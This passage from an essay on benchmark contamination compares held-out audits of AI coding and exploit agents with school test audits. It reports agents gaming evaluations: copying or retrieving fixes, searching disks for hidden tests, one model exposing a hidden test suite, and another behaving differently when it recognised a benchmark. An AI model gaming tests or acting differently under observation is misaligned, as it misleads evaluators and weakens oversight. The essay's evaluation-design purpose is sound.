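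Private code is a stricter check because an agent can't have memorised the fix and can't download it. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) divides its tasks into 731 public ones, 276 from startups' private code, and 858 unpublished ones that mirror the public set but come from different open-source projects. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the startups' code, and GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. With so few private tasks, Opus 4.1's drop could be chance. GPT-5's larger drop probably isn't, but the startups' code may be harder than the public tasks.

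Test settings can affect scores more than the choice of problems does. GPT-5 scores 41.8% on the same public tasks on Scale's leaderboard, apparently because it could take up to 250 turns there instead of 50. Comparing that score with its 14.9% on the private tasks would give a gap of 27 points instead of 8.

For current models, the nearest equivalent is DeepSWE, a set of 113 newly written tasks whose solutions were never added to the public projects, according to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 73.7% on DeepSWE, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that it scores 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE's tasks are also longer, so the 23-point difference can't be attributed to inflation alone. But the 97% is suspicious in itself, because OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 of the 500 problems, mostly tests that reject correct solutions,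 and Opus 5 failed only 15. It must have passed at least 67 of the faulty problems by remembering the fix, finding it, or guessing what the tests required.

### Recent software vulnerabilities

OpenAI ran a similar check on hacking ability with a new version of ExploitBench, which measures whether an agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Its models might have learned about old vulnerabilities in training, so the new version used 20 serious flaws from June to August 2026, all in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code.

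| Model | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 73.0 |

The drops are a poor measure of memorisation because other factors may have lowered the scores. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% to a 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% when the model ran into fewer limits, which would reduce its drop to 67 points. Some of the 20 flaws may also be impossible to exploit in the required way, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%.

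The difference between the models is more informative. Astra led by 21.5 points on the old test, where it reached the maximum, and by 27.5 on the new one, even against GPT-5.6 Sol's better result. Its lead held up on the new test, unlike DeepSeek-V3's gain or most of the reading gain in Texas. Memorised vulnerabilities may have raised both models' scores on the old test, but they can't explain Astra's lead on the new one, where the vulnerabilities are too recent to have been memorised.

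### What each gap mixes together

A drop can come from memorised or retrieved answers, overfitting, or harder problems. Overfitting here includes writing code to satisfy particular tests and tuning models or harnesses to one benchmark. The four designs differ in which of these causes they can reveal.

| Held-out test | Reveals memorised answers? | Reveals retrieved answers? | Reveals overfitting? | What else lowers the score |
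|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests on the same task (SpecBench) | No | No | Yes | Features that are harder to combine than to write |
| New public issues (SWE-rebench) | Yes | Only if the agent can't reach the new fix | Yes | Harder or faulty tasks |
| Private code (SWE-bench Pro) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Different kinds of project |
| New vulnerabilities (OpenAI) | Yes | Only if the agent can't find a published attack | Yes | Harder or impossible targets, turn limits |

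Hidden tests on the same task can't reveal copying, because a copied fix is usually correct and passes them. They would have missed nearly all the retrieval that Jain found at Cursor. Using new issues doesn't rule out retrieval either, since the fix is online as soon as a project accepts it. SWE-rebench (2026) therefore switches off web search in Claude Code and Codex, and its staff checked by hand that another agent, Junie, hadn't used the web to find answers.

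An evaluator can separate some of the causes by changing one thing at a time:

$$\text{public} - \text{held-out} = (\text{public} - \text{sealed}) + (\text{sealed} - \text{held-out})$$

"Sealed" is the score on the public tasks when the agent can't reach the answers. The first bracket measures how much retrieval adds to the score, and the second combines the effects of memory, tuning and task difficulty. Cursor reran Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and measured the first at 14.1 points. Scores on the 858 unpublished tasks would be the natural way to measure the second, but Scale Labs keeps them off its public leaderboards.

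### Lessons from school testing

Several writers have compared AI evaluation with school exams in general terms. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) compares the pursuit of benchmark scores to test-driven schooling and proposes a way to audit how much a score depends on contamination. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that AI evaluations lack the supervisors, identity checks and appeals that important human exams have, and that developers can submit as often as they like and choose which results to report. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* applies Koretz's principle that a score matters only for the conclusions it supports. The more specific parallels below are inferences from the school and agent studies, not findings published in them.

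An audit test needs low stakes, for AI developers as for schools, so that nobody has a reason to prepare for it. Deng and colleagues built their benchmark from public code whose licences discourage its use in commercial training. But once developers were competing on the benchmark, the best public score more than tripled in eight months, and by the end agents were copying its fixes. Like the school district's replacement test, it had become the official test and needed an audit of its own. Low stakes matter less when the problems are newer than the model. OpenAI advertised Astra's result on the summer's vulnerabilities, which raised the stakes, but it could hardly have trained the model on them because nobody had found them yet.

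Tests for AI agents can also use unpredictable content, as proposed for schools. SWE-rebench's problems change every month, but they all come from GitHub, and its developers have published 21,336 tasks of the same kind that anyone can train on. Model developers can therefore still predict the form of new problems, which is why school researchers wanted questions that vary in style as well as content. Changing the test also makes scores harder to compare over time, a drawback Neal accepted in his proposal for schools. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on January 2026's problems and 58.5% on February's, after SWE-rebench had removed a limit on steps and begun naming some functions that the tests call. Models tested in the same month can still be compared, though February had only 57 problems.

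The Chicago schools confirmed statistical signs of cheating by retesting classrooms, and Cursor's sealed rerun of Opus 4.8 showed that retesting is also valuable for agents. An evaluator who reruns only the suspicious passes needs a control group, like Chicago's randomly chosen classrooms, because a model that passes a task half the time without cheating will fail about half of its reruns, which could be mistaken for cheating.

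Agent evaluations do worst at matching the audit's content to the original test. Private startup code differs from open-source code, recent browser flaws may be harder to exploit than old ones, and SpecBench's held-out tests are harder by design. Koretz and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by using pupils from two other districts to put their tests on a common scale. Zhao and colleagues could do the same by running both sets of tests on programs whose authors had never seen the visible tests. The existing C compiler is a single example of such a program.

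### How agents differ from pupils

Agents are easier to audit than pupils in some ways. An evaluator can run the same model on the same task a hundred times, with and without internet access. The model won't get tired, and it won't remember earlier attempts unless the harness lets it. The transcript also records how the agent reached its answer, while Jacob and Levitt had to infer cheating from patterns of answers, so researchers can investigate directly why an agent's score dropped.

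Agents are harder to audit than school pupils because they may search for the audit test and be able to reach its files. Gui found models searching the disk for hidden tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a hidden test suite during METR's evaluation. Hidden tests for agents should therefore stay on a separate machine until the run is over. This doesn't prevent a model from behaving differently when it suspects an audit, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when a single line identified the task as a benchmark.

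Developers, like the teachers and principals in Chicago, gain from high scores, and they can tune a model to a benchmark or publish only its best results. The agent gains nothing from the published score, but training may have taught it to game tests anyway, so lowering the stakes for the developer would not be enough to stop it.
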